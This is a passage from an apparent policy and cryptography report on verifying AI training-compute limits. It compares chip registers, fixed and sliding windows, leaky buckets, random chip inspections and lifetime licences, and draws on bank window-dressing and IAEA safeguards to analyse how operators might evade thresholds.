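They could also divide the budget in advance. If operator $o$ gets a share $B_o$ and the shares add up to $B$, each operator can prove its own bound separately, and together the proofs imply the pooled bound. However, an operator that needs more than its share cannot use another's unused budget unless the treaty lets them trade shares.

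### Chips missing from the list

Every one of these statements covers the chips in $S$ and no others. Suppose $u$ chips are missing from the list, each with a top speed $H$. An accepted proof then guarantees only that

$$\text{true total} \;\le\; B + u\,H\,T$$

An operator that hides 3,858 example chips can do another 10^25 FLOP on them in thirty days. With 317 hidden chips, it can do the same amount in a year.

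The list therefore has to come from somebody other than the operator. The verifier takes it from a chip register, a record of every AI chip and its owner, and checks that the operator has supplied a signed commitment for every listed chip in every epoch. With hourly epochs, the example fleet would produce 7.2 million commitments in thirty days. If one is missing, the verifier can reject the proof or count that chip as having run at full speed for that hour. This check reveals to the verifier how many chips the operator has.

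Shavit describes how a register could work. Fewer than two dozen factories could make efficient AI chips in 2023, and inspectors could count what they produce. Each batch would then pass through a chain of custody, in which the last holder answers for anything that disappears, until the register records the finished chip's permanent identity number and its owner. Owners would report each sale and each broken chip, and an unusually large number of broken chips would prompt an investigation. Ansari rates such registers as feasible in the near term.

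Chips already sold are much harder to list. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that smuggled chips leave no formal record and that governments may stockpile chips before a limit takes effect. States may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Even a government that has listed every chip on its territory has to convince its rivals that the list is complete. Barnett thinks a register is easier to start now, while AI chips are concentrated in a few large data centres, but he expects the number of chips elsewhere to grow.

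A small percentage gap in the register is more serious for a larger fleet. If the register omits 1 per cent of a 10,000-chip fleet, the missing chips can do 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP in thirty days, about a fortieth of the bound. For a 100,000-chip fleet, the same percentage gap allows 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the bound.

A complete register would still not show who is using a chip. An owner could sell a chip without reporting the sale, or lend it out and take it back before an inspection. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector asks for a particular chip and compares its serial number with the register, which catches a chip that is permanently gone. Location checks catch some of the other cases. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen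 such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A chip can also stay in its rack while someone else uses it over the network. The register and the location check are both still correct, and the work counts toward the owner's total. This is ordinary cloud computing, so a rule can hardly forbid it. If the owner's own work stays under its bound, the borrower can use the rest of the allowance.

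The verifier can subtract the registered and destroyed chips from the number the factories have made to find how many are missing worldwide, then lower the bound to allow for them. With 1,000 missing example chips, a 10^25 threshold over thirty days becomes a bound of 7.4 × 10^24. The verifier does not know who has the missing chips, and any operator might have all of them, so it has to subtract the full 2.6 × 10^24 from every operator's bound. The bound reaches zero once 3,858 chips are missing.

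## Fixed and sliding time windows

A complete list of chips still leaves the period to choose. The obvious choice is a fixed window, a period with set start and end dates, after which the count begins again at zero. Let $c(t)$ be the work that all the listed chips did in epoch $t$. If each window has length $w$, the operator proves

$$\sum_{t\, \in\, \text{window } k} c(t) \;\le\; B \quad \text{for every window } k$$

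Fixed windows require only one range proof each, and the verifier keeps only one sealed running total. Problems arise at the dates where one window ends and the next begins.

### Straddling a boundary

A stretch of time no longer than $w$ can touch two windows. The operator may do $B$ in each, so the stretch can hold up to $2B$. The operator reaches $2B$ by using one full allowance at the end of a window and another at the start of the next, which is called boundary straddling.

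Suppose each proof covers a fixed thirty-day window with the usual bound of 10^25 FLOP. The example fleet is idle until the middle of day 19 of one window, then runs at full speed for 23 days. It does 10^25 FLOP by the end of day 30 and another 10^25 in the next window. Both proofs pass, although the fleet has done 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single uninterrupted run, twice the European threshold.

An operator needs at least 7,716 example chips to fit the whole $2B$ into thirty days. With 5,000 chips, the most that any thirty days can hold is the fleet's capacity, 1.3 × 10^25. Over longer stretches the gain stays about the same size. A stretch of length $L$ touches at most $\lceil L/w \rceil + 1$ windows, so straddling adds roughly one extra allowance however long the stretch is. (An operator can also build up a large total just by using its ordinary allowance in every window.)

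A verifier who wants to keep fixed windows could halve the bound to 5 × 10^24. Any thirty-day stretch overlaps at most two windows, so its total could not exceed the threshold of 10^25. But a fleet that runs steadily at 20 per cent of full speed would then fail the check, although it does barely more than half the threshold in any thirty days.

Shorter windows also help. With a bound of 3.33 × 10^23 for each day, any thirty-day period overlaps at most 31 windows, which together allow at most 1.03 × 10^25. The operator loses flexibility, however, because the fleet can run at full speed for only about nine hours a day. A two-day job that needs every chip at full speed would exceed the daily bound.

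A third possibility is to hide the dates. Because Pedersen commitments can be combined in any grouping, the verifier can wait until the work is over, choose the start dates at random, multiply the matching commitments and ask for the range proofs. The operator with the 23-day run would pass only if a boundary fell exactly in the middle of it. An operator who did 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 13.9 days would pass only if a boundary fell within a 9.3-day stretch in the middle of the run, which has a 31 per cent chance of happening. Shavit's covert adversary would not accept those odds. But an honest operator can't know the dates either, so to be sure of passing it has to stay under the bound for every possible start date. A drafter might as well write that requirement into the statement.

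### How banks respond to reporting dates

Straddling takes planning around known dates, and economists have measured how much of this planning banks do. Bank regulators limit borrowing through the leverage ratio, roughly a bank's capital divided by its total assets. According to *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter‑End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (2017), a Liberty Street Economics post by New York Fed staff, banks based in the euro area, Switzerland and Japan reported this ratio as of the last day of each quarter. American and British banks reported most of its components as daily averages. Both groups borrow in the same American market, so researchers can compare them.

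Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, used confidential daily repo records from July 2008 to July 2014. A repo is a short loan, often overnight, in which the borrower hands over securities and agrees to buy them back. Munyan estimated how far borrowing departed from its normal level for the quarter on each of the five business days before and after quarter-end. European banks normally borrowed about $856 billion. Their borrowing was $48 billion below that level five days before quarter-end and $151 billion below it on the last day of the quarter. One day later, it had recovered more than half of the drop. Their borrowing hardly changed at other month-ends.

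American banks, which also had to report quarterly averages, had borrowing $11 billion below a normal level of $725 billion on the last day of the quarter, a gap too small to tell from noise. Their borrowing rose at 13 of the 24 quarter-ends and fell at 11, while European banks' borrowing fell at all 24.

Munyan found that money market funds, which lend heavily in this market, were left with nearly $20 billion at quarter-end that they could not invest. This indicates that lenders did not cause the drop by withdrawing their cash. A foreign bank's leverage in one quarter also strongly predicted how much it cut back at the end of the next. Munyan allows that other differences between American and foreign banks may contribute. For Japanese banks, Munyan found a clear quarter-end dip, but Liberty Street Economics later reported little change.

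Liberty Street Economics also looked at a part of the market where dealers lend to one another. There the accounting rules count only a bank's net position, the difference between what it borrowed and what it lent. European banks lent a net $33 billion on ordinary days and less than $0.25 billion on quarter-end dates. Their gross activity, borrowing plus lending, fell by less than $20 billion, so the net figure that the regulator read fell much more than the underlying business did.

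SUERF's *Window dressing of regulatory metrics* uses daily data from September 2016 to June 2021 and finds the pattern at every period-end. It estimates that repos on the balance sheets of 36 large euro-area banks fell by about 12.5 per cent before quarter-ends and by up to 25 per cent before year-ends.

Banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system (G-SIBs) face extra requirements, and regulators have scored them on year-end figures. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) attributes about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives, or 3 to 5 per cent of global activity, to that scoring. Their working paper, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (2024), uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing how banks with more and less to gain change their behaviour over the same dates. The other half of the fall has other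 causes, and some of it would happen without any regulator.

American Banker's *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt* quotes analysts at the Bank for International Settlements warning that the leverage ratio "may end up being met only four times a year". The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed replacing year-end figures with averages, preferably daily ones, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*. The IIF (2024), an association of financial firms, replied that the proposal did not rest on robust evidence. Its members would bear the cost of daily reporting, and the studies above seem to conflict with its reply, at least for repos.

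A quarter-end figure is weaker than a fixed-window total. If an operator had to prove only that its fleet was idle on the last day of every thirty, it could do 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the other 29. The daily averages that American banks report are closer to a fixed-window total, and those banks showed no dip, so the comparison is good evidence for counting every day. The evidence on straddling is indirect, since none of these studies looked for banks that bunched activity on both sides of a boundary. But European banks moved about $150 billion around a known date every quarter for six years, and a developer who can choose when a training run starts would find straddling easier than that.

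### The sliding window

A sliding window is a period of set length that moves forward with time. The operator proves a bound for the window that ends at every epoch:

$$\sum_{s=t-n+1}^{t} c(s) \;\le\; B \quad \text{for every epoch } t$$

Here $n$ is the number of epochs in a window, which is 720 for hourly epochs and a thirty-day window. The straddling fleet now fails the check in its 278th hour at full speed, whatever the date. It can continue only as the early hours of its run drop out of the window, thirty days after it ran them.

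The proofs cover the thirty-day windows that begin on the hour. A window that begins at 12:40 contains the last 20 minutes of one epoch, then 719 whole epochs, then the first 40 minutes of another. The first 720 of those epochs total at most $B$, so the window can exceed $B$ by at most the compute the fleet performs in the final 40 minutes. For any start time, the excess is less than one epoch's peak output, which is 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP for the example fleet, or 0.36 per cent of the bound.

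If the chips' clocks agree, the worst case is half of that. The last 720 epochs also hold at most $B$ and leave out only the opening 20 minutes, and the smaller of the two leftovers can't exceed half an epoch. A drafter who wants no excess can lower $B$ by one epoch's peak output, to 9.96 × 10^24.

Adding up 720 readings afresh every hour would be wasteful, and nobody has to. Let $D(t)$ be the product of all the chips' commitments for epoch $t$, a commitment to $c(t)$. If $V(t)$ is the commitment to the window's total, then

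$$V(t) = V(t-1) \cdot \frac{D(t)}{D(t-n)}$$

Multiplying by $D(t)$ adds the newest reading, and dividing by $D(t-n)$ removes the oldest. The prover updates the total and the sum of the random numbers in the same way, then supplies a range proof that the new total is at most $B$.

Suppose a window has three epochs, the bound is 12, and the readings are 3, 5, 4, 2, 6 and 7. The first total is 3 + 5 + 4 = 12. The next is 12 + 2 − 3 = 11, and then 11 + 6 − 5 = 12. All three pass. The last total is 12 + 7 − 4 = 15, which exceeds the bound, so the prover can't produce a valid proof.

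The 2025 survey *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* describes how the cryptocurrency Monero uses the same additive property to check that the money going into a transaction equals the money coming out.

The sliding window requires 720 range proofs a month instead of one. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) gives an idea of how long each would take. It measures how much each anti-money-laundering rule adds to a proof that a blockchain transfer complies. Checking a 64-bit amount against a reporting threshold added 68 constraints, for a total of 8,825, and had no detectable effect on the proving time of about 1.05 seconds. (A bound of 10^25 FLOP fits in 64 bits if the counters report in billions of FLOP.) At 1.05 seconds each, 720 proofs take 12.6 minutes. A bare range proof should take less time, since the 1.05 seconds also includes a signature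 check and other rules.

The scheme also needs little storage. Once the verifier has checked the signatures on an hour's 10,000 chip commitments, it can multiply them into one and discard the originals. It then keeps 720 hourly commitments, about 23 kilobytes on a common elliptic curve. The prover has to keep 720 hourly totals and their random numbers. If it loses one, it can no longer update the window's total when that hour leaves the window.

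### Epoch length

The epoch sets both the excess and the amount of proving:

| Epoch | Epochs in 30 days | One epoch's peak output, as a share of 10^25 | Proving time per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 43,200 | 0.006% | 12.6 hours |
| 1 hour | 720 | 0.36% | 12.6 minutes |
| 1 day | 30 | 8.6% | 32 seconds |

An hour looks like a sensible epoch length. The meter errors calculated earlier are several per cent of the bound or more, so using shorter epochs to cut the excess from 0.36 per cent to 0.006 per cent would gain almost nothing. With daily epochs, the excess is as large as some of those errors. An hour is also about how often O'Gara and colleagues would save a chip's count to permanent memory.

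Hourly readings don't require hourly proofs. The verifier can multiply 24 hourly commitments to get a daily one and move the window forward a day at a time. This takes 30 range proofs a month and allows an excess of up to a day's output. If the verifier becomes suspicious, it can use the hourly commitments to ask about a particular stretch, though it learns a little more about the pattern of use from every further proof.

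### The leaky bucket

A leaky bucket is a running balance that rises with use, drains at a set rate and may never exceed a set size. Let $b(t)$ be the balance at the end of epoch $t$, $e$ the epoch's length in seconds, $\rho$ the drain rate in FLOP per second and $\sigma$ the size of the bucket. The rule is

$$b(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; b(t-1) + c(t) - \rho e\bigr), \qquad b(t) \le \sigma$$

Suppose the bucket drains 4 units per epoch, holds 10 and starts empty. Readings of 9, 1, 0 and 12 give balances of 5, 2, 0 and 8. The third reading would take the balance to −2, but the rule sets it to zero so that an idle operator can't save up unlimited credit. A further reading of 7 takes the balance to 11, which breaks the rule.

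The idea comes from computer networks. In 1986 Jonathan Turner proposed a counter for each user, now called a leaky bucket, which goes up when the user sends a packet of data and comes down at regular intervals. If a packet would push the counter over a threshold, the network discards the packet. Parekh and Gallager (1993) used leaky buckets to bound the longest delay a packet could suffer. Their bound doesn't depend on the statistics of the traffic, which network engineers rarely know. A verifier is in a similar position, since the operator picks the workload and may pick the worst one.

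Unlike a packet, which a network can discard, a computation can't be undone. An operator therefore has to watch its own balance and pause jobs before the bucket overflows, because no valid proof exists after an overflow.

The rule limits every interval at once. The balance is never smaller than the expression inside the maximum, so for every epoch $u$

$$c(u) \;\le\; b(u) - b(u-1) + \rho e$$

Add this up over consecutive epochs from $s+1$ to $t$, with a combined length $L$. All the balances in between cancel:

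$$\sum_{u=s+1}^{t} c(u) \;\le\; b(t) - b(s) + \rho L \;\le\; \sigma + \rho L$$

The last step holds because $b(t)$ is at most $\sigma$ and $b(s)$ is at least zero. In the small example, the final two epochs held 12 + 7 = 19 units, which exceeds the two-epoch limit of 10 + 8 = 18. An interval that starts and stops partway through epochs lies inside a run of whole epochs less than $2e$ longer, so its limit is at most $2\rho e$ higher.

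The converse also holds if the bucket starts empty, so a workload fails the check only if the work in some interval of length $L$ exceeds $\sigma + \rho L$. Suppose the balance goes over $\sigma$ at epoch $t$. The maximum has had no effect since the balance was last zero, so the balance equals the work done since then minus $\rho L$. The work in that interval therefore exceeds $\sigma + \rho L$.

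To prove compliance, the prover commits to each new balance and shows three inequalities:

$$b(t) \ge 0, \qquad b(t) \ge b(t-1) + c(t) - \rho e, \qquad b(t) \le \sigma$$

The verifier can itself compute the commitment to the middle expression by multiplying the previous balance's commitment by $D(t)$ and by $g^{-\rho e}$. Each inequality then requires one range proof.

These conditions are looser than the rule because they let a prover commit to a balance higher than the true one. The limit still holds, since its derivation used only these three inequalities, and overstating the balance only leaves the prover less room. Proving the exact maximum would be more complicated and would not help the verifier.

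The drafter still has to choose $\sigma$ and $\rho$, and reusing the window's numbers allows too much compute. With $\sigma$ = 10^25 and a drain of 10^25 every thirty days, the limit for thirty days is 2 × 10^25, the same as for a straddled fixed window. To keep every thirty-day stretch at or below $B$, the drafter needs $\sigma + \rho w = B$. Such a bucket rejects every workload that the sliding window rejects, along with many that the window allows.

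### Spending limits in private payments

Designers of private payment systems have had to solve a similar problem, because governments want to limit anonymous spending and users want to keep their payments private. The survey of payment systems describes a design by Gross, Sedlmeir and colleagues for a digital currency issued by a central bank. Each account records how much its owner has spent in the current period, and the owner proves in zero knowledge that this total is within the limit. Gross and colleagues interviewed economic, legal and technical experts, who judged the system feasible, though this is weaker evidence than a deployment. Another design in the survey, PRCash, caps how much a user can receive anonymously within a set period.

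A limit that resets each period is a fixed window, so a user with a daily limit could use one allowance just before midnight and another just after. This may not matter for retail payments, and the survey considers such limits suitable when the aim is to stop large-scale abuse. It matters more for a compute threshold, because the extra allowance can go into the same model.

Brugeres, Languille and colleagues, in *Fast, Private and Regulated Payments in Asynchronous Networks*, built a payment system that works more like a leaky bucket that never drains. Each user holds a single "compliance coin" containing the sealed total of everything they have ever sent. Each payment uses up the old coin and creates a new one, with a proof that the new total equals the old total plus the payment and stays under a cap. Generating the proof takes about 7 seconds on one processor core and 2 seconds on six,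 roughly twice as long as without the regulatory checks. Verifying it takes about 5.6 milliseconds.

Using up the old coin stops a user from going back to an earlier, lower total. A compute verifier can prevent this more easily because it knows which operator it is checking. It keeps the latest sealed balance and accepts a new one only if the proof starts from that balance.

Some payment designs avoid adding up a total. The survey describes systems that give each user a budget as a special token. In one of them, UTT, a user who has spent the budget must give up privacy or go to an auditor. For compute, a regulator could issue 1,000 tokens of 10^22 FLOP each every thirty days. If it issued them all at the start of each period, an operator could again straddle the boundary between two periods. If it released one every 43 minutes and limited how many the operator could hold, the tokens would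 allow exactly the same workloads as a leaky bucket with the matching size and drain rate.

The hourly proofs in a bucket form a long chain, and a verifier who joins late might not want to check every link. *Proof of Source of Funds* (Kavousi, Seres and Wang, 2026) uses incrementally verifiable computation, in which each new proof also establishes that the previous one was valid, so the verifier checks only the latest proof. The paper's system proves where cryptocurrency came from, not how compute was used. Extending a proof by one transaction took about 1.8 seconds, and verifying the result took 1.5 milliseconds. At that speed, a year of hourly updates would take 4.4 hours of proving.

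*Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a review of digital payment designs, calls such methods prohibitively slow with well-established cryptography and considers the faster variants too new to have a track record. Speed matters less for compute, because an operator has an hour before the next proof is due, while a shopper has to wait for one at the till. The newness of the cryptography is a concern in both cases.

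The review also notes that limits on individual users need a central register of identities, just as a compute bound for each cloud customer does. If an operator with a full bucket sells its chips to a new subsidiary whose bucket starts empty, the group immediately gains another $\sigma$. To prevent this, the bucket's balance should transfer with the chips, or the verifier should treat the companies as one operator.

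### Bursts, records and refusals

A drafter could, for instance, choose either a deep or a shallow bucket for the example fleet. The deep bucket holds 5 × 10^24 FLOP and drains 5 × 10^24 FLOP every thirty days. The shallow one holds 10^24 FLOP and drains 10^25 FLOP every thirty days. The table assumes hourly epochs and ignores the small excess at their edges.

| Statement | Most in any 30 days | Longest run at full speed | Sealed values the verifier keeps | Inequalities per 30 days |
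|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 2.0 × 10^25 | 23.1 days | 1 | 1 |
| Sliding window | 1.0 × 10^25 | 11.6 days | 720 | 720 |
| Deep bucket | 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.2 days | 1 | 2,160 |
| Shallow bucket | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.9 days | 1 | 2,160 |

Four workloads then show what each statement refuses:

| Workload | Fixed window | Sliding window | Deep bucket | Shallow bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% of full speed, all year | passes | passes | fails on day 31 | passes |
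| Ten days at full speed in every thirty, otherwise idle | passes | passes | fails on day 8 | fails on day 2 |
| Two unrelated seven-day jobs at full speed, one on each side of a boundary | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| One 23-day run across a boundary | passes | fails | fails | fails |

Only the last of these is a single run above 10^25 FLOP. The fixed window allows it. The sliding window rules it out, but also rules out the pair of unrelated jobs, which together used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks. Any statement about all the work on the chips that rules out the long run will also rule out some pairs of compliant jobs like this one.

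The buckets reject more usage. The deep one drains at 19 per cent of the fleet's speed, so it rejects a steady customer whose thirty-day total never reaches the threshold. The shallow one allows steady use but rejects a job that needs the whole fleet for two days.

A sliding window best matches the goal of a verifier who wants to know how much compute went into any thirty days, and its 23 kilobytes of storage are no reason to prefer a bucket. A bucket suits a verifier who wants to limit both short bursts and the long-run rate, or a device with little permanent memory. A chip that kept its own balance could slow down before the bucket overflowed, as Turner's network drops packets, without reporting to anyone. But as with a rate cap on each chip, a limit on the whole fleet would depend on a reliable count of the chips.

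## Slow accumulation and lifetime totals

A sliding window stops an operator from using two allowances back to back, but it still gives the operator a fresh allowance every thirty days for as long as the chips last. Pacing means staying under the bound in every period while building up a large total over many periods. Over $k$ windows, a paced run can reach

$$k \times B$$

with a valid proof for every window. The bound limits only the average rate of work, which for 10^25 FLOP in thirty days is 3.86 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

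Suppose a developer wants to use the example fleet for one run of 10^26 FLOP, the Californian threshold. With no bound, the run takes 116 days. Under the sliding window, a fleet working steadily at 39 per cent of full speed finishes in 300 days. The developer can finish slightly sooner by running at full speed for the first 11.6 days of every thirty and then stopping, so that the tenth and last burst ends on day 282. Buying more chips hardly helps, because the tenth burst can't start until nine whole windows have passed, so no fleet can finish in under 270 days.

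| Statement | Shortest time to 10^26 FLOP on the example fleet |
|---|---|
| No bound | 116 days |
| Fixed window | 263 days |
| Sliding window | 282 days |
| Shallow bucket | 297 days |
| Deep bucket | 570 days |

The run finishes sooner under the fixed window than under the sliding one because it can straddle two fixed windows. It takes longest under the deep bucket because the bucket drains only 5 × 10^24 FLOP every thirty days. All of these statements allow the run.

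### What delay buys

The sliding window adds 166 days to the run, which gives other people more time to discover it. The discovery has to come from an inspector, a whistleblower or some other source, because ten accepted proofs are the same whether the fleet spent the time training one model or serving thousands of customers.

A slow run also falls behind. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. At that pace, a run that matches the world's largest when it starts is only about a third of the size of the largest by day 282, while a run at full speed would finish at about two thirds. Falling behind matters to a company in a race, but much less under a treaty that holds everyone back, because the cheat's rivals are not moving ahead in the meantime.

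A developer who settles on a design at the start of a 282-day run may be unable to use better training methods that others discover during the run. But the same progress weakens the bound. If the compute needed for some capability halved every year, after two years a bound of 10^25 would allow what took 4 × 10^25 when the drafter chose it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, guided by broad capability tests.

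A drafter can lengthen the delay by lowering the bound. Making a 10^26 run last about three years requires a thirty-day bound of 2.7 × 10^24, or 11 per cent of the example fleet's capacity. NVIDIA's engineers measured roughly twice that average utilisation on their own training clusters, so an ordinary training company with 10,000 chips would exceed the bound.

Delaying a run is enough only if someone is looking for it by other means and can act before it ends, or if a late model is worth little to the operator. Shavit notes that once a model exists, people can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware, so finding the run after it ends may be too late.

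### Abrupt and protracted diversion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, also has to watch for fast and slow cheating. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

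The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes two ways of taking that much. In an abrupt diversion, a state removes a significant quantity from its declared stock in a single action. In a protracted diversion, it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, the time between two full stock-takings at a facility. Inspectors can pick up an abrupt diversion by checking the stock between stock-takings, and can look for a protracted one by comparing the books with the measured stock over the whole period. The agency's inspection goal for a facility has a timeliness part, which covers abrupt diversion during the calendar year, and a quantity part, which covers the total missing over the balance period.

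The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gave target detection times for abrupt diversion, which were meant to roughly match the time a state would need to turn the diverted material into bomb components, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Time to convert it | Target detection time (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
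| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The match is only approximate, since a state could finish converting stolen metal well before the month ended. The agency could accept longer detection times for a state where it had found no undeclared material or activities. The 2022 edition treats detection time as an estimate for planning how often to inspect, and describes an approach tailored to each state.

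A compute statement with only a thirty-day bound covers abrupt use but not protracted use. Following the IAEA's approach would mean adding a limit on total compute over a longer period, but this would heavily restrict honest operators. A bound of 10^25 FLOP in any 365 days would hold the example fleet to 3.2 per cent of its capacity.

The same tactic also works across the end of a balance period. A state that took 4 kilograms of plutonium in each of two periods would have a significant quantity, although it took less than one in either period. Inspectors might still notice the missing 4 kilograms by measuring the remaining plutonium. Past computation leaves no stock to measure, so a verifier has only the records that the chips made at the time.

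The IAEA's reasoning about conversion times suggests that detection has to be quicker for AI. A developer can use a model as soon as training ends, or even use a saved copy from partway through, so there is very little conversion time. A verifier therefore needs to find a training run while it is still going.

### Inspecting chips at random

A verifier can also look for slow runs without adding up any readings. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware copies the part of the model in its memory at random moments and saves each copy with a short fingerprint that the operator cannot alter. The verifier later picks chips at random, inspects them for tampering and reads the fingerprints. The operator must then produce a training record that accounts for each one. The fingerprints stay on the chip after the run ends, whereas a windowed total drops old readings.

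The number of chips to inspect is

$$s \;\ge\; \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\!\left(1-\dfrac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right)\right)}\cdot\frac{T_m}{T}$$

The symbols come from Shavit but have new meanings here. The verifier inspects $s$ chips every $T_m$ days and wants to catch, with probability $p$, a run of $H$ FLOP that lasts $T$ days. The operator owns $C$ chips, each of which can do $a$ FLOP a day and saves $f$ copies a day on average.

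The run needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips, so a chip picked at random took part with probability $H/(aTC)$. The chance that a participating chip saved at least one copy in a monitoring period is $1-e^{-fT_m}$. The product of these two probabilities is the chance that one inspection finds something. The verifier makes $sT/T_m$ inspections over the whole run, and the formula keeps the chance that all of them miss no larger than $1-p$.

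In the example fleet, a run of 10^25 FLOP over a year needs 317 of the 10,000 chips. With one saved copy every ten days and monthly inspections, each inspection has a 3 per cent chance of catching the run. A 90 per cent chance of catching it, which the IAEA's 2001 glossary called a high detection probability, takes about 75 inspections over the year, or six or seven a month.

The guarantee covers only runs of at least $2H$ FLOP. A copy from the first $H$ FLOP is not evidence of a violation, because the operator might have stopped before reaching the threshold. The run has to continue for another $H$ FLOP before the verifier has a good chance of finding a later copy. With $H$ set at 10^25, the 75 inspections cover runs of 2 × 10^25 and above. To cover runs from 10^25, the verifier has to set $H$ at 5 × 10^24 and make about 150 inspections a year. Shavit thinks missing a run that exceeds the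 threshold by less than a factor of two may have limited consequences, since a model improves slowly with extra compute.

Using fewer chips for longer barely improves an operator's chance of escaping detection. If it uses half as many chips, each inspection is half as likely to hit one, but the run lasts twice as long and the verifier makes twice as many inspections. The expected number of hits stays the same, and the chance of no hits barely changes. Shavit calculates that stretching a run by up to 100 times lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent. For a run that would have used a fifth of the operator's chips, the calculated chance of escape rises from 10 to 12.7 per cent. Smaller runs gain even less. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the run leaves the same number of copies spread over more chips, and a random inspection is more likely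 to find one.

Pacing therefore defeats a windowed bound but hardly affects random inspection. This result is theoretical, and it holds only if the verifier keeps inspecting at the same rate for as long as the run lasts and the operator's training records are hard to fake. Shavit leaves the second condition as an open problem. The guarantee also does not cover chips that are exempt from saving copies, and some chips have to be exempt because nobody can yet reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing.

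The number of inspections looks manageable for the largest runs. If Shavit's ten million chips were each three times as fast as an H100, catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within thirty days of its end, with 90 per cent probability, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

### Counters that never reset

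The direct remedy for pacing is a total that never resets. In the general statement, the period $W$ becomes the whole life of the chips. The verifier multiplies each hour's commitment into one running product and never divides anything out, so it keeps a single sealed value. Because readings are never negative, a proof that today's total is below the bound also shows that it was below the bound on every earlier date. Frequent proofs are useful only for catching a violation early.

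A lifetime total also uses up honest operators' allowances:

| Lifetime cap | 1,000 chips at 20% of full speed | 10,000 chips at 20% | 10,000 chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 years | 58 days | 11.6 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16 years | 1.6 years | 116 days |
| 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 50 years | 5 years | 1 year |

An operator that exceeds a sliding-window limit can pass again once enough old work drops out of the window, but one that reaches a lifetime cap can never pass again, whatever the work was for. For the 10,000 chips to run for five years at 20 per cent of full speed, the cap has to be at least 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An operator that saved the whole allowance for one run could then train a model with 32 times the compute of the European threshold.

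A lifetime cap on each chip has the same weakness as a rate cap on each chip: an operator can spread a run over more chips. To permit the same five years of honest use, the cap must allow 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP per chip, so 317 chips could together perform 10^25 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adding limits on cluster size or a central licence server. A lifetime cap on each chip does at least tie an operator's total to the number of chips it has ever bought, which a register can record.

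No deployed scheme shows how to treat chips that change hands, so the rule has to be worked out from arithmetic. Suppose an operator must prove that the chips it owns today have performed at most 10^25 FLOP in total over their lifetimes. It could do 9 × 10^24 FLOP, sell all its chips, buy new ones and start again from zero. A buyer of 5,000 used chips with 10^21 FLOP on each counter would start halfway to the cap without having done any computation.

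It would be fairer to charge each hour's work to whoever owned the chip in that hour. The verifier can look up the owner in the register and multiply each commitment into that owner's total. As with the leaky bucket, related companies would have to share one total.

Repairs cause less trouble if the counters report regularly. When a counter fails, the verifier already has its earlier commitments and can assume the chip ran at full speed during the missing hours. If the chip enforces its own cap and reports nothing, a replacement chip brings a new allowance. With a cap of 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP per chip, replacing 3 per cent of 10,000 chips in a year would add 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the European threshold. The manufacturer could load each replacement with only what the old chip had left, but only if it could read the old chip's counter. Someone would also have to confirm that the old chip no longer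 works.

### Licences that run out

A lifetime cap is easier to accept if someone can raise it later. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design called offline licensing, in which a regulator issues each chip a quota of metered work. Each licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the chip's identity, a licence number and a number of clock cycles. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks for a new licence. It accepts the licence only if the identity and signature are valid and the licence number is higher than any it has used before. The chip then records the number, adds the cycles to its meter and counts down as it works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner supplies another licence.

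Petrie's example licence is for 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a second uses up in about six and a half days. One licence for each chip in the example fleet allows up to 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second licence for each chip raises the maximum total above 10^25 FLOP.

The design loses any unused allowance when the chip powers off, so an operator who restarts a chip on the second day loses more than four days of it. Saving the balance would take permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and existing chips may have very little. Petrie suggests recording used licences in one-time fuses, and estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip has 100 spare bits and burns one for each licence, each licence must cover at least 18 days for the chip to run continuously for five years. One such licence per chip would allow the example fleet 1.6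 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European threshold. Alternatively, the chip could send a fresh request to the regulator each time it starts, and would then need no record of old licences.

A lifetime counter saved every hour would need 43,800 updates in five years, far more than the spare fuses could record, so it probably needs new hardware. In 2024, Petrie thought licensing could arrive within a year through a firmware update to existing chips with common security features. This version would be open to physical attack, although Petrie expects attacks to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

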